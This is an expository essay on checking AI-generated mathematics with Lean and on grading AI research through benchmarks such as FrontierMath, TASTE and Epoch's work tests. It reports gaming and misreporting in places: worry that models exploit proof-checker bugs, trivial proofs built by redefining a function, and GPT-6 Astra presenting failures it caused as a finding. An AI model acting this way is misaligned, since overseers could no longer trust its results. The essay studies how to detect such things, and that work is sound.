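The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., and a standard method extends it to complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the remaining zeros have real part 1/2. If true, this would tightly limit how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

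Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), which lists four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed an AI-generated proof. The certificate, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), uses them as its criteria: the formal statement must be right, the code must compile, the code must prove that statement and no other, and the proof must be valid. Programs did nearly all the checking for the last three.

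| Check | Problem it would reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | missing or broken parts | no errors; dozens of people repeated it |
| List the axioms | a hidden assumption | only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the statements | a proof of a different theorem | two independent programs found an exact match |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | steps that entered the code unchecked | all 175,187 files accepted |
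| Run other people's proof checkers | a bug in Lean's own kernel | several accepted the whole proof |

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, 62 gigabytes of plain data that cannot run as a program. Lean source code, by contrast, can execute arbitrary commands while it compiles, so malicious code could in theory interfere with the result.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded how long each check took. One independent checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Five files exceeded the default step limit of a third checker and passed once Sutherland raised it. Older versions of two programs could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Somebody had to read the logs to find out that neither problem was an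 error in the mathematics.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate set of checks on computers at the University of Waterloo. Michael Rubinstein compiled the files, listed the axioms, replayed the proof through the kernel and ran nanoda, all without errors. His checks covered all five theorems in the release, including the generalized hypothesis for a wider family called Dirichlet *L*-functions.

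On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of some 76,000 lines, about 1/220 the length of the original. It proves the same five statements, so nobody had to study them again. Rubinstein ran the shorter version through six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it.

### The part that people had to read

A person still has to decide whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If it doesn't, a valid formal proof will prove something other than the intended theorem, which is called a statement mismatch. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* calls the underlying problem the "faithfulness gap".

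For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement that people had to read is very short. This is Mathlib's definition, one piece at a time.

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number *s*, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at *s*, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, ..., |
| `s ≠ 1` | and *s* is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of *s* is 1/2. |

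The fourth line excludes the point 1, where the zeta function has no value. A Lean function has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib's zeta function returns a value there that has no mathematical significance.

The third line depends on what ℕ means. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, so *n* + 1 starts at 1 and the line excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Many textbooks start the natural numbers at 1. With that definition, the line would no longer exclude −2. The statement would then be false without any change to its text, because −2 is a zero whose real part is not 1/2.

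The same definition has the opposite effect on Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard gives an example much like this one:

`∀ x y z k : ℕ, k > 2 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k`

The statement looks like the theorem, but it is false in Lean, where ℕ includes 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It would be correct if ℕ started at 1. Lean still compiles it, because stating something false breaks no rule, and only an attempt to prove it would fail.

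An error that makes a statement too strong is therefore likely to show up, since nobody can prove a false statement. Errors that make it too weak are more dangerous. Suppose someone redefined `riemannZeta` as a function that equals 1 everywhere. It would have no zeros, so the statement would be trivially true and provable in a line or two. A reader who looked only at the five lines in the table would not notice the change.

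The definition came from elsewhere, which protects against this. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described Mathlib's zeta function and its formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months before Alpöge's release. Specialists had already examined both, and the comparison programs confirmed that the new proof used them unchanged.

The other four theorems needed a fresh reading because the release defines their statements itself. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, notes that the entire claim is in two of the 175,187 files. Sutherland's logs give a rough measure of how much that claim depends on. The five statements and everything they rest on come to 51,692 declarations, Lean's term for individual definitions and lemmas, compared with 1,468,418 for the full proof, or 3.5%. Nearly all of those 51,692 come from Mathlib,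 which many people had already checked for other purposes.

### Axioms and the kernel

A formal proof can also go wrong by assuming what it should prove. Lean lets an author declare any statement as an axiom, including the theorem itself, and the marker "sorry" works by adding such an axiom. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and for this proof it listed three, all of which are used in ordinary mathematics. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another makes related objects equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. The third, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection.

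Some projects might reasonably add an axiom, for example to stand in for a known result that would take years to formalise. Rute (2025), writing on the Lean community's forum, accepts this in principle but thinks each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A benchmark that allowed extra axioms would need a specialist to judge each one.

The kernel is the small part of Lean that decides whether each step of a proof is valid, so a kernel with a bug might accept a false proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people had found very few serious bugs in the kernel until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them and a short spike of discoveries followed in Lean and other proof assistants. Some users worried that a model asked for a hard proof might exploit a bug instead of finding a valid proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen a model do this unless someone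 told it to.

The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different programmers, on the assumption that they won't all share a bug. The Lean Kernel Arena, a collection of these checkers, now has 36. Breitner went further with con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. Breitner had just finished it when the community needed it for the Riemann hypothesis.

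### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

Almost everyone who now accepts the Riemann hypothesis does so because Lean accepted the proof. One can fairly object that this is an appeal to authority, with a program replacing a famous professor, since these people are relying on reports from those who ran the checks. Sutherland's instructions call for about 100 gigabytes of memory, more than most home computers have, and few people who accept the result have read the rules that the kernel applies.

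The best reply is that nobody has to rely on them, because the data, programs and rules are public, and a sceptic who doubts the existing checkers can write another. Outsiders had no comparable way to examine the confidential refereeing of Mochizuki's papers. Mathematicians also relied on other people's checking long before Lean. Most of those who cite Wiles's theorem have never gone through his proof, and in the summer of 1993 many mathematicians trusted an incomplete version.

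Lean cannot provide a reason that a person can follow. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that he values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, and for that purpose the check is enough. Someone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true has to wait. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, a 265-page draft written with three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but does not yet prove any of them outright. Readers still have to go to the Lean code for the missing parts.

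### Grading a problem that nobody has solved

Earlier benchmarks could only include problems whose answers people knew or could check. Somebody had to know the answer to each FrontierMath problem, and First Proof needed referees who could follow each argument. With Lean, the maker of a benchmark only has to state the question correctly, so a mathematician can set a conjecture they have no idea how to prove and still have any attempt checked reliably.

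With computer checking, a specialist also has to read each formal statement only once, whereas referees have to grade new proofs for every system. Suppose a benchmark has 68 problems and tests five systems, which makes 340 attempts. Grading a written proof for each attempt at First Proof's rate of 1.5 expert-days per proof would take 510 expert-days. Reading the 68 formal statements at two hours each would take 17 expert-days, and testing a sixth system would add no expert time.

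Epoch AI has two benchmarks of unsolved problems. It began with one that avoids Lean altogether.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

For this benchmark, Epoch AI chose research problems whose solution is an object that is hard to find but easy for a program to test, like the factors of a large number. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular group of symmetries, called M₂₃. Mathematicians believe one exists and have looked for it without success, but a computer could quickly test a candidate.

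Other problems ask for a construction that works for every whole number. A program can't test every number, so it runs the proposed method on selected cases that nobody has solved and that are too large for brute-force search. Passing these is strong evidence, but not proof, that the method works in general.

Contributors to the 14-problem pilot estimated how long the best-suited mathematician would need for an even chance of solving each problem. Their estimates ranged from a few weeks to ten years. In the first tests, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier variants with known answers. They made little progress on the actual unsolved problems, and sometimes identified a problem as open and stopped working on it.

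The benchmark has since grown to 50 problems. Its main weakness is that some problems may have no solution of the required kind. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) cites Epoch's estimate that 10–40% are unsolvable, which would be 5 to 20 problems. A system that solved every solvable problem might therefore score from 60% to 90%, and nobody could tell that it had reached the limit. The testing programs can also be wrong. Epoch withdrew two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

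Requiring a testable object also excludes most of mathematics. Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*. A disproof would have suited the benchmark, because a program can test a single zero in the wrong place, but a proof would not have qualified. The benchmark therefore could not have graded the most famous result that AI has produced so far.

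Epoch decided against using Lean because many fields lacked the necessary definitions, some problems might have been possible to state but not to solve in Lean, and Lean probably still had bugs that models could exploit. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who helped choose the problems, saw another advantage in ordinary programs. They test whether a system can find new mathematics without also testing whether it can translate the argument into Lean, which is harder in many areas.

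### FrontierMath Erdős

By September 2026, Epoch had built a Lean benchmark as well. It uses questions posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand. Bloom catalogues them on a website, where 652 were still open when he made his selection. He had previously criticised using them to measure AI progress, because many were obscure and turned out to be easy once anyone looked at them.

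For the benchmark, Bloom picked 68 conjectures that seemed difficult and interesting. He required that a human's solution to each would deserve publication in a leading journal. He acknowledges that the choice reflects his own taste. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and a single new idea might conceivably settle all seven. Three others are versions of one question, how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture, so a system that found the answer could earn three marks for one discovery.

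Fifty of the formal statements came from Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. At the launch, Epoch AI acknowledged that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. It was looking for specialists to review the statements again.

Each system gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It works without internet access but has a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it must prove the conjecture or its negation. A program called Comparator then compiles the submission on a separate, sealed system and accepts it only if

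- the theorem is identical to Epoch's copy, along with every definition beneath it
- the proof uses only the three standard axioms
- the whole proof passes when replayed through the kernel.

The first condition blocks the trick of redefining the zeta function. The last covers Lean options and programming techniques that can let a proof compile with an unchecked step.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, settled two conjectures in the run that Epoch published in September 2026. The other four systems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, settled none.

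If GPT-6 Astra and one of the others were equally good and differed on two problems, there would be a 50% chance that one of them resolved both. Repeated attempts make luck a less likely explanation. Across all of Epoch's runs, GPT-6 Astra resolved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. A system of the same ability would probably not have missed both.

The budget affected the score. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Epoch metered its spending at an older model's rates, which were about half the real ones. The model also disproved problem 1 in that run, but Epoch did not count it because the true cost was $405. In further attempts with larger budgets, the model resolved problems 548 and 571, bringing the total to five. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem resolved.

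Erdős posed Problem 1 in 1931. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers, none larger than *N*, in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two have this property. For four numbers, they give 1, 2, 4 and 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and lower *N* from 8 to 7. Erdős conjectured that *N* can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, however small, some set has an *N* below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

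These scores predate both OpenAI's October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They may also understate how much mathematics the systems could do, because an argument gets no credit until it is written in Lean. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, took 1.2 million lines to formalise. Most of those lines were needed for a deep earlier theorem that the paper could cite but Lean's library did not yet contain. A system may find the key idea and then use up a $300 budget on this kind of work.

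### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Fixing the statement in advance prevents a system from choosing an easier one. OpenAI's October release had no such safeguard, since the company supplied both the papers and the Lean code. Buzzard estimates that in about 38 of 290 cases with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but its main Lean theorem matches only a corollary. A grader who counted every paper with working Lean code as machine-checked would have been wrong in about 13% of cases.

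A statement written in advance can still differ from the intended question. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. Lean accepted nine resolutions covering seven problems, but only four of those problems were unambiguously solved.

| Problem | What the agent settled | What remained |
|---|---|---|
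| 12 | two of its three parts | the third part |
| 138 | a variant that Erdős also posed | the main problem |
| 741 | the first part under two readings of "density" | a third reading |

The answer to problem 741 depends on how density is defined. Density is the share of whole numbers that belong to a set, but this share may keep fluctuating as one counts further, so mathematicians have several ways to define it. The agent disproved the claim for one definition and proved it for another. Both proofs are correct, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which question Erdős was asking. Bloom made such choices before testing began, and usually took the hardest version when a problem had several.

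Allowing disproofs adds the risk that a system gets credit for exploiting a mistake in a problem's statement. If the flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem were in the benchmark, a system could disprove it with three zeros and earn full marks. Two of the five conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolved were disproofs, so those statements deserved extra scrutiny. Bloom's summaries of both describe substantial arguments, with no sign of a loophole in the wording. As a precaution, a benchmark maker can also have models spend a few minutes trying to disprove every statement, since an accidental flaw usually has a counterexample that is quick to find.

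Checking a statement becomes much harder when Mathlib lacks the definitions. Buzzard points to a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. He also discusses the company Axiom's announcement of a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. The essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines in a library that AI wrote, and reading them at a hundred lines an hour would take 56 hours. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list.

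He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, a real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This argument does not cover a definition that is too broad, because a list that lets in extra groups is easier to prove complete. Someone still has to read those 5,600 lines to check for definitions that are too broad.

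Lean code can also prove the right theorem by a different route from the paper it accompanies, just as Flyspeck's formal proof differed from Hales's paper. The theorem is then certain, but the paper may still contain a mistake. A benchmark that scores only theorems can ignore such mistakes, but one that grades written arguments needs a reader to compare the paper with the code.

People also have to decide whether a result is worth having. Bloom thinks a solution to any of the 68 problems would probably contain important new ideas, but famous problems are sometimes solved by a small change to known methods. Comparator gives both kinds of solution the same mark. Bloom compared the repeated solutions from GPT-6 Astra and provisionally counted three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, but he expects that judging properly how different they are will take time.

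The shortage of readers also affects plans to formalise mathematics on a large scale. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support the aim but warn that rushing it would probably do lasting damage. A large AI-written library that nobody has examined is a weak foundation for a benchmark, because every statement built on it relies on unchecked definitions.

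### Subjects that Lean can and cannot grade

The approach works best for problems that can be stated briefly in terms Mathlib already defines. Number theory and combinatorics fit well, and most of Bloom's 68 problems come from them. Areas of geometry and topology that depend on more complex definitions will become easier to include as Mathlib grows. Lean can also grade some software, since a program's correctness can be stated as a theorem to prove once someone has specified exactly what the program should do. LeanEval, a benchmark from the organisation that develops Lean, includes such tasks.

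Even in pure mathematics, a proof-or-disproof format leaves out valuable work. A system that showed one of the 68 conjectures to be at least as hard as a famous unsolved problem would score nothing, although mathematicians might consider that the best available result on it for decades. Some conjectures may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. A system also gets no credit for asking a good question. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right lemma is often much harder than proving it.

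In the sciences, Lean can check only the mathematical part of an argument. Hales's list of formalised theorems includes a recent result on the Navier–Stokes equations. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from the equations, but it takes measurement to find out whether the equations describe the water in a particular pipe. Lean cannot evaluate experiments or research proposals either, so people still need to grade a benchmark of such work.

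## Grading research work that no program can check

Until someone runs a proposed experiment, the proposal can only be graded against a specialist's opinion of it. Several benchmarks in 2026 graded AI systems this way. Their makers had to find out how much specialists agree, because no system can reliably match an opinion that other specialists would dispute.

### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two proposals experienced researchers prefer. The proposals are for research on AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. The benchmark has 92 pairs, and a model that guesses should score about 50%.

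An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic, and the model worked backwards from these to the questions that might have motivated them. After the researchers discarded some questions and added others, the model wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions, or 135 in all.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the results. Four of them read the proposals for each question, scored each from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements one-on-one and revised their scores. They had 90 minutes to read and score the proposals for five questions, or six minutes per proposal. This is a minute more than the limit for reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam. A reader of the forum post *TASTE* objected that this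 was too little time to form a considered opinion. Even so, the reading and discussion took about 90 researcher-hours, or about an hour for each pair in the final benchmark.

A pair entered the benchmark only if one researcher still felt strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the reference answer, so each answer in the key is one person's opinion. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs. Without this cap, one proposal would have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs.

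Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, and the weakest model scored about 41%. The margin of error on 92 pairs is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing. The other models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5, could not be distinguished from guessing. Fable 5 scored 48% when it used less reasoning effort.

Two biases lowered the models' scores. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

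### The highest meaningful score

Baig and colleagues estimated how well a person would do by comparing the answer key with scores from researchers who had rated the same proposals but had not discussed them with the author of the reference answer. Often none of these researchers had read both proposals in a pair, so the team took one researcher's score for each proposal and compared the two. The results agreed with the answer key on 77% of the 85 pairs for which this comparison was possible, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

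The 77% is a rate of agreement, and the highest score a system can earn through good judgement depends on why the researchers disagree. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *a*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.77

which gives *a* ≈ 0.87. The key would then be wrong for 13% of the pairs, and a system that always chose the better proposal would score 87%.

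Suppose instead that all researchers agree on 54% of the pairs and are evenly divided on the other 46%. Two of them would again agree 77% of the time, because 0.54 + 0.46/2 = 0.77. But on the divided pairs, the answer key records only its author's opinion. Even a system with complete data on the field's opinions would match the key on only about half of them, for an overall score of about 77%.

Any mixture of the two cases puts the limit between 77% and 87%. A system that scored 95% would have to predict the personal preferences of the people who made the answer key. When Baig and colleagues showed models sample judgements, some models often looked for the techniques that particular researchers liked, so the standard version of the test leaves the samples out.

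The limit would have been much lower without the filters. Before discussion, and counting judgments made with any level of confidence, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs. By the same calculation, the highest meaningful score would then be between 53% and 62%, which leaves almost no room to distinguish a good judge from random guessing. The filters made the benchmark usable by removing the close pairs, so a high score would not show that a model can judge close pairs.

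### Errors that more judges remove, and disagreements they don't

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort the reasons for disagreement.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
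| They expected a technique or a future AI system to behave differently | 23% |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

The top two rows, 26% of the total, are errors. A researcher who misread a paragraph will normally withdraw the objection once a colleague points to the right line. The proportion was about the same in GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam. After reading the official explanations, specialists recognised that they had made clear mistakes in about a quarter of the cases where they had disagreed with the answer key.

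Differences in expectations and in weighting, which make up 44%, can remain however carefully people read the work. If two researchers disagree about whether a technique will work on future systems, one of them may turn out to be wrong, but nobody can yet tell which. If one cares more about novelty and the other about tractability, no experiment will show that either is mistaken.

Asking more people helps reduce errors because different people tend to make different ones. For each of the two explanations of the 77%, the next table shows the highest score possible with good judgement if a majority vote decided each reference answer.

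| Researchers voting on each pair | If all disagreement is independent error | If researchers are evenly divided on 46% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 77% |
| 3 | 95% | 77% |
| 9 | over 99% | 77% |

In the right-hand column, a larger panel makes the answer key look more authoritative without making it more predictable. A second panel of nine would reverse the first panel's vote on half of the divided pairs, just as a new panel of three could reverse the verdict on Mochizuki's proof.

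Extra judges also fail to remove mistakes that they all share. Suppose each judge's score contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and all of them share another error with a standard deviation of 0.5, perhaps because they trained in the same programme and missed the same literature. The standard error of the average of *n* judges is

√(0.5² + 1²/*n*)

The error is 1.12 points with one judge, 0.71 with four and 0.51 with a hundred. Most of the reduction comes from adding the first three extra judges, and the error never falls below half a point however many are added. All ten TASTE researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so some shared error is likely.

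Discussion has a similar weakness. Partners who correct each other's misreadings can also talk each other into a view that nobody else holds. After researchers talked in pairs, their agreement with people outside their own pair fell slightly, from 53% to 49%, though this may be chance. Among strongly confident researchers, it rose from 59% to 68%.

Reviewers can disagree substantially even when several people grade each piece of work. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were rerun. This implies an acceptance rate of about 25%. Two committees accepting papers at random at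 that rate would disagree on 37.5% of them, so the NeurIPS committees did better than chance, though not by a wide margin.

### When the only qualified judge is a rival

Some developers have tested AI research agents by submitting the agents' papers to conferences. Kirgis and colleagues think acceptance is weak evidence, partly because it is somewhat random and partly because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. They instead used what they call a shadow evaluation, in which an AI agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors, who know the question best, grade the result.

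The agents worked on two research questions. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that the data fed to an AI model for tables have changed in character. Each question came from a paper that its human authors had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but had not made public, so the agents could not look up the findings. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, rented graphics processors and full web access.

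The persona paper received a 2 and the table paper a 1 on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, and both scores are clear rejections. The agents had handled the engineering well, fixing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments by themselves. The human authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

The agents then gave up on those ideas too soon. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and treated the failures as findings. The table agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute found the persona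 agent's experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

Criticism did not help the agents much. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own review tool did not recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them unread.

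Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. That agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It found a real dataset, whereas the other agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes, but it made no new contribution either.

An author who has spent months on a question can spot a weak experiment that a conference reviewer with a few hours would miss, but also has a reason to prefer one answer. Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already committed to his own method. A grader in that position may undervalue an approach because it is unfamiliar, or find a result convincing because it resembles the grader's own.

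Both graders are also among the study's authors, so they were not independent of it. Members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and the rejections support that view. First Proof had a milder version of this issue when Richard Schwartz refereed solutions to a problem he had contributed, but at least one other specialist read each of those solutions.

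Bias probably did not decide these two cases. Anyone can count pages, and the AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human authors, including the hand-picked data. A score of 1 or 2 is also far enough from acceptance that a slightly biased grader would have reached the same verdict. A single point of bias could decide the outcome for a borderline paper, and future agents are likely to produce more borderline papers.

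Both AI-written papers were poor, so the study also can't show whether the human authors would have recognised a strong answer that differed from theirs, or whether the AI reviewers would ever have accepted anything. A larger set of papers would help, but each one needs willing authors and days of their time. Taken alone, two failures out of two are compatible at 95% confidence with any success rate up to about 78%. The low scores and the similar failings in the repeat run are better evidence than the count of failures.

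### An employer's standard

Epoch AI avoided the problem of rival authors by grading models on its own everyday work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and experiment design. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

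Epoch staff graded the models' work against a rubric, a list of requirements that they would also apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. They warn that this doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task.

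Research can score well on a rubric despite a fatal flaw. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, when they were caused by the limit it had set. The work could still satisfy many rubric items because the code ran and the report had a conclusion.

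In November, Epoch published results for six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch expects a contractor to. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

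The hand-graded scores differ from what one would expect from Epoch's own Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model.

| Round | Model | Score on Epoch's work | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 65% | 169 |
| October | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 166 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% | roughly tied with Fable 5.2 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% | roughly tied with GPT-6.2 Astra |

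In November, two models with about the same index score were 17 points apart on Epoch's work. Hong and colleagues give reasons to expect such gaps. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models to do well on them. In October, the models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and worst on tasks that required judgement. An index built from automatically graded tests is likely to miss tasks that require judgement.

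Part of the 17 points could be due to chance. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, a model that dropped from 80% to 30% on one task would lose four or five points from its average. More attempts would reduce this uncertainty, but staff would have to grade each one by hand.

Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This helps explain why they stopped at a first attempt, since a model has no reason to revise a draft it already rates as better. It also suggests that AI models may be unreliable judges if used in place of experts.

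Epoch's standard has more authority for some tasks than for others. In October, Fable 5.1 made a chart crowded with information, while an Epoch designer made a clean one. The chart was for Epoch's readers and had to match Epoch's style, so its staff are the right people to judge which is better, though another organisation could reasonably choose differently. But whether an experiment can answer its question does not depend on who commissioned it. The staff's verdict on an experiment is a prediction, and it could be wrong in the same way as the preferences in TASTE.

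### Waiting for the outcome

A benchmark can grade research proposals against what later happened instead of relying on predictions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents read the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with the papers that the same communities published in 2026. The test could be this large because no specialist had to read each proposal. The agents found the general directions reasonably well but had trouble turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers later pursued.

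Grading AI proposals by whether they match published papers is questionable, because a brilliant idea that nobody else had counts as a miss. *IdeaTaste* addresses this by having experts rate proposals and real papers without knowing which was which. The AI proposals that matched no human paper received the lowest ratings, so they were probably weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. That conclusion still depends on the experts' predictions of which ideas would succeed.

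Such predictions are often wrong. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) cites earlier research in which experts' judgements of ideas often reversed once somebody had carried the ideas out. Its own benchmark, Taste-Bench, uses points in long tasks where an AI agent could have gone in either of two directions. It labels one direction as better based on the record of what happened afterwards, and the model under test has to choose without seeing that record. Advice from a model trained to make these choices raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. This is good evidence that the labels capture something useful, but the method only works for tasks that have a recorded measure of success.

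In protein design, laboratory tests can supply that measure. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular molecule in the body, called a target, and designers try to find new proteins that do the same. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that laboratory tests of proteins based on designs from GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, showed evidence of binding across five targets. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) gives the count as 35 of 322 proteins, or about 11%.

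The designs could be graded without experts agreeing on whether they looked promising. A biochemist who thought one of the 35 was hopeless would have been wrong about its binding, no matter how many colleagues agreed. More testing would also reduce the uncertainty. With 322 proteins, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, and testing four times as many would halve it.

An 11% success rate means something different here from an exam score of 11%, because a designer may need only one protein that works. If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of binding, the chance of finding at least one binder among 20 would be

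1 − 0.891²⁰ ≈ 90%

In practice some targets are harder than others, and designs for the same target may fail for the same reason, so the chance for a particular target could be much higher or lower.

A laboratory test shows whether a protein attached to its target under the conditions used. People still have to choose those conditions and decide how strong a signal counts as binding. A protein can also bind without changing what the target does, or bind to other molecules and cause harm. Further experiments can check for these problems, though the ones in patients take years. Whether the five targets were worth choosing is again a matter of research judgement, and two specialists could disagree about it for the same reasons as the researchers in TASTE.

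The count of 35 also depends on more than GPT-6.2's ability. The model designed the proteins' shapes, but specialised biology models helped supply the amino acid sequences and select candidates for testing. Separating their contributions would take another experiment in which the same specialised models worked on shapes from a different source and the same laboratory tested the results against the same five targets.

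## Methods that ask less of the expert

Refereeing 39 solutions for First Proof took about 60 expert-days in June 2026. Several research groups have looked for ways to score AI systems with much less reading. Some ask experts to judge a single disputed step, while others filter out most of the wrong answers before an expert sees them.

### Ruling on one alleged error

Marro and colleagues describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which the usual benchmarks no longer measure progress. It begins when at least one of four things happens:

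- people can't reliably write questions that challenge the best systems
- they can't confirm the reference answers
- they can't judge a complete answer
- they can't tell a hard question from an ambiguous one.

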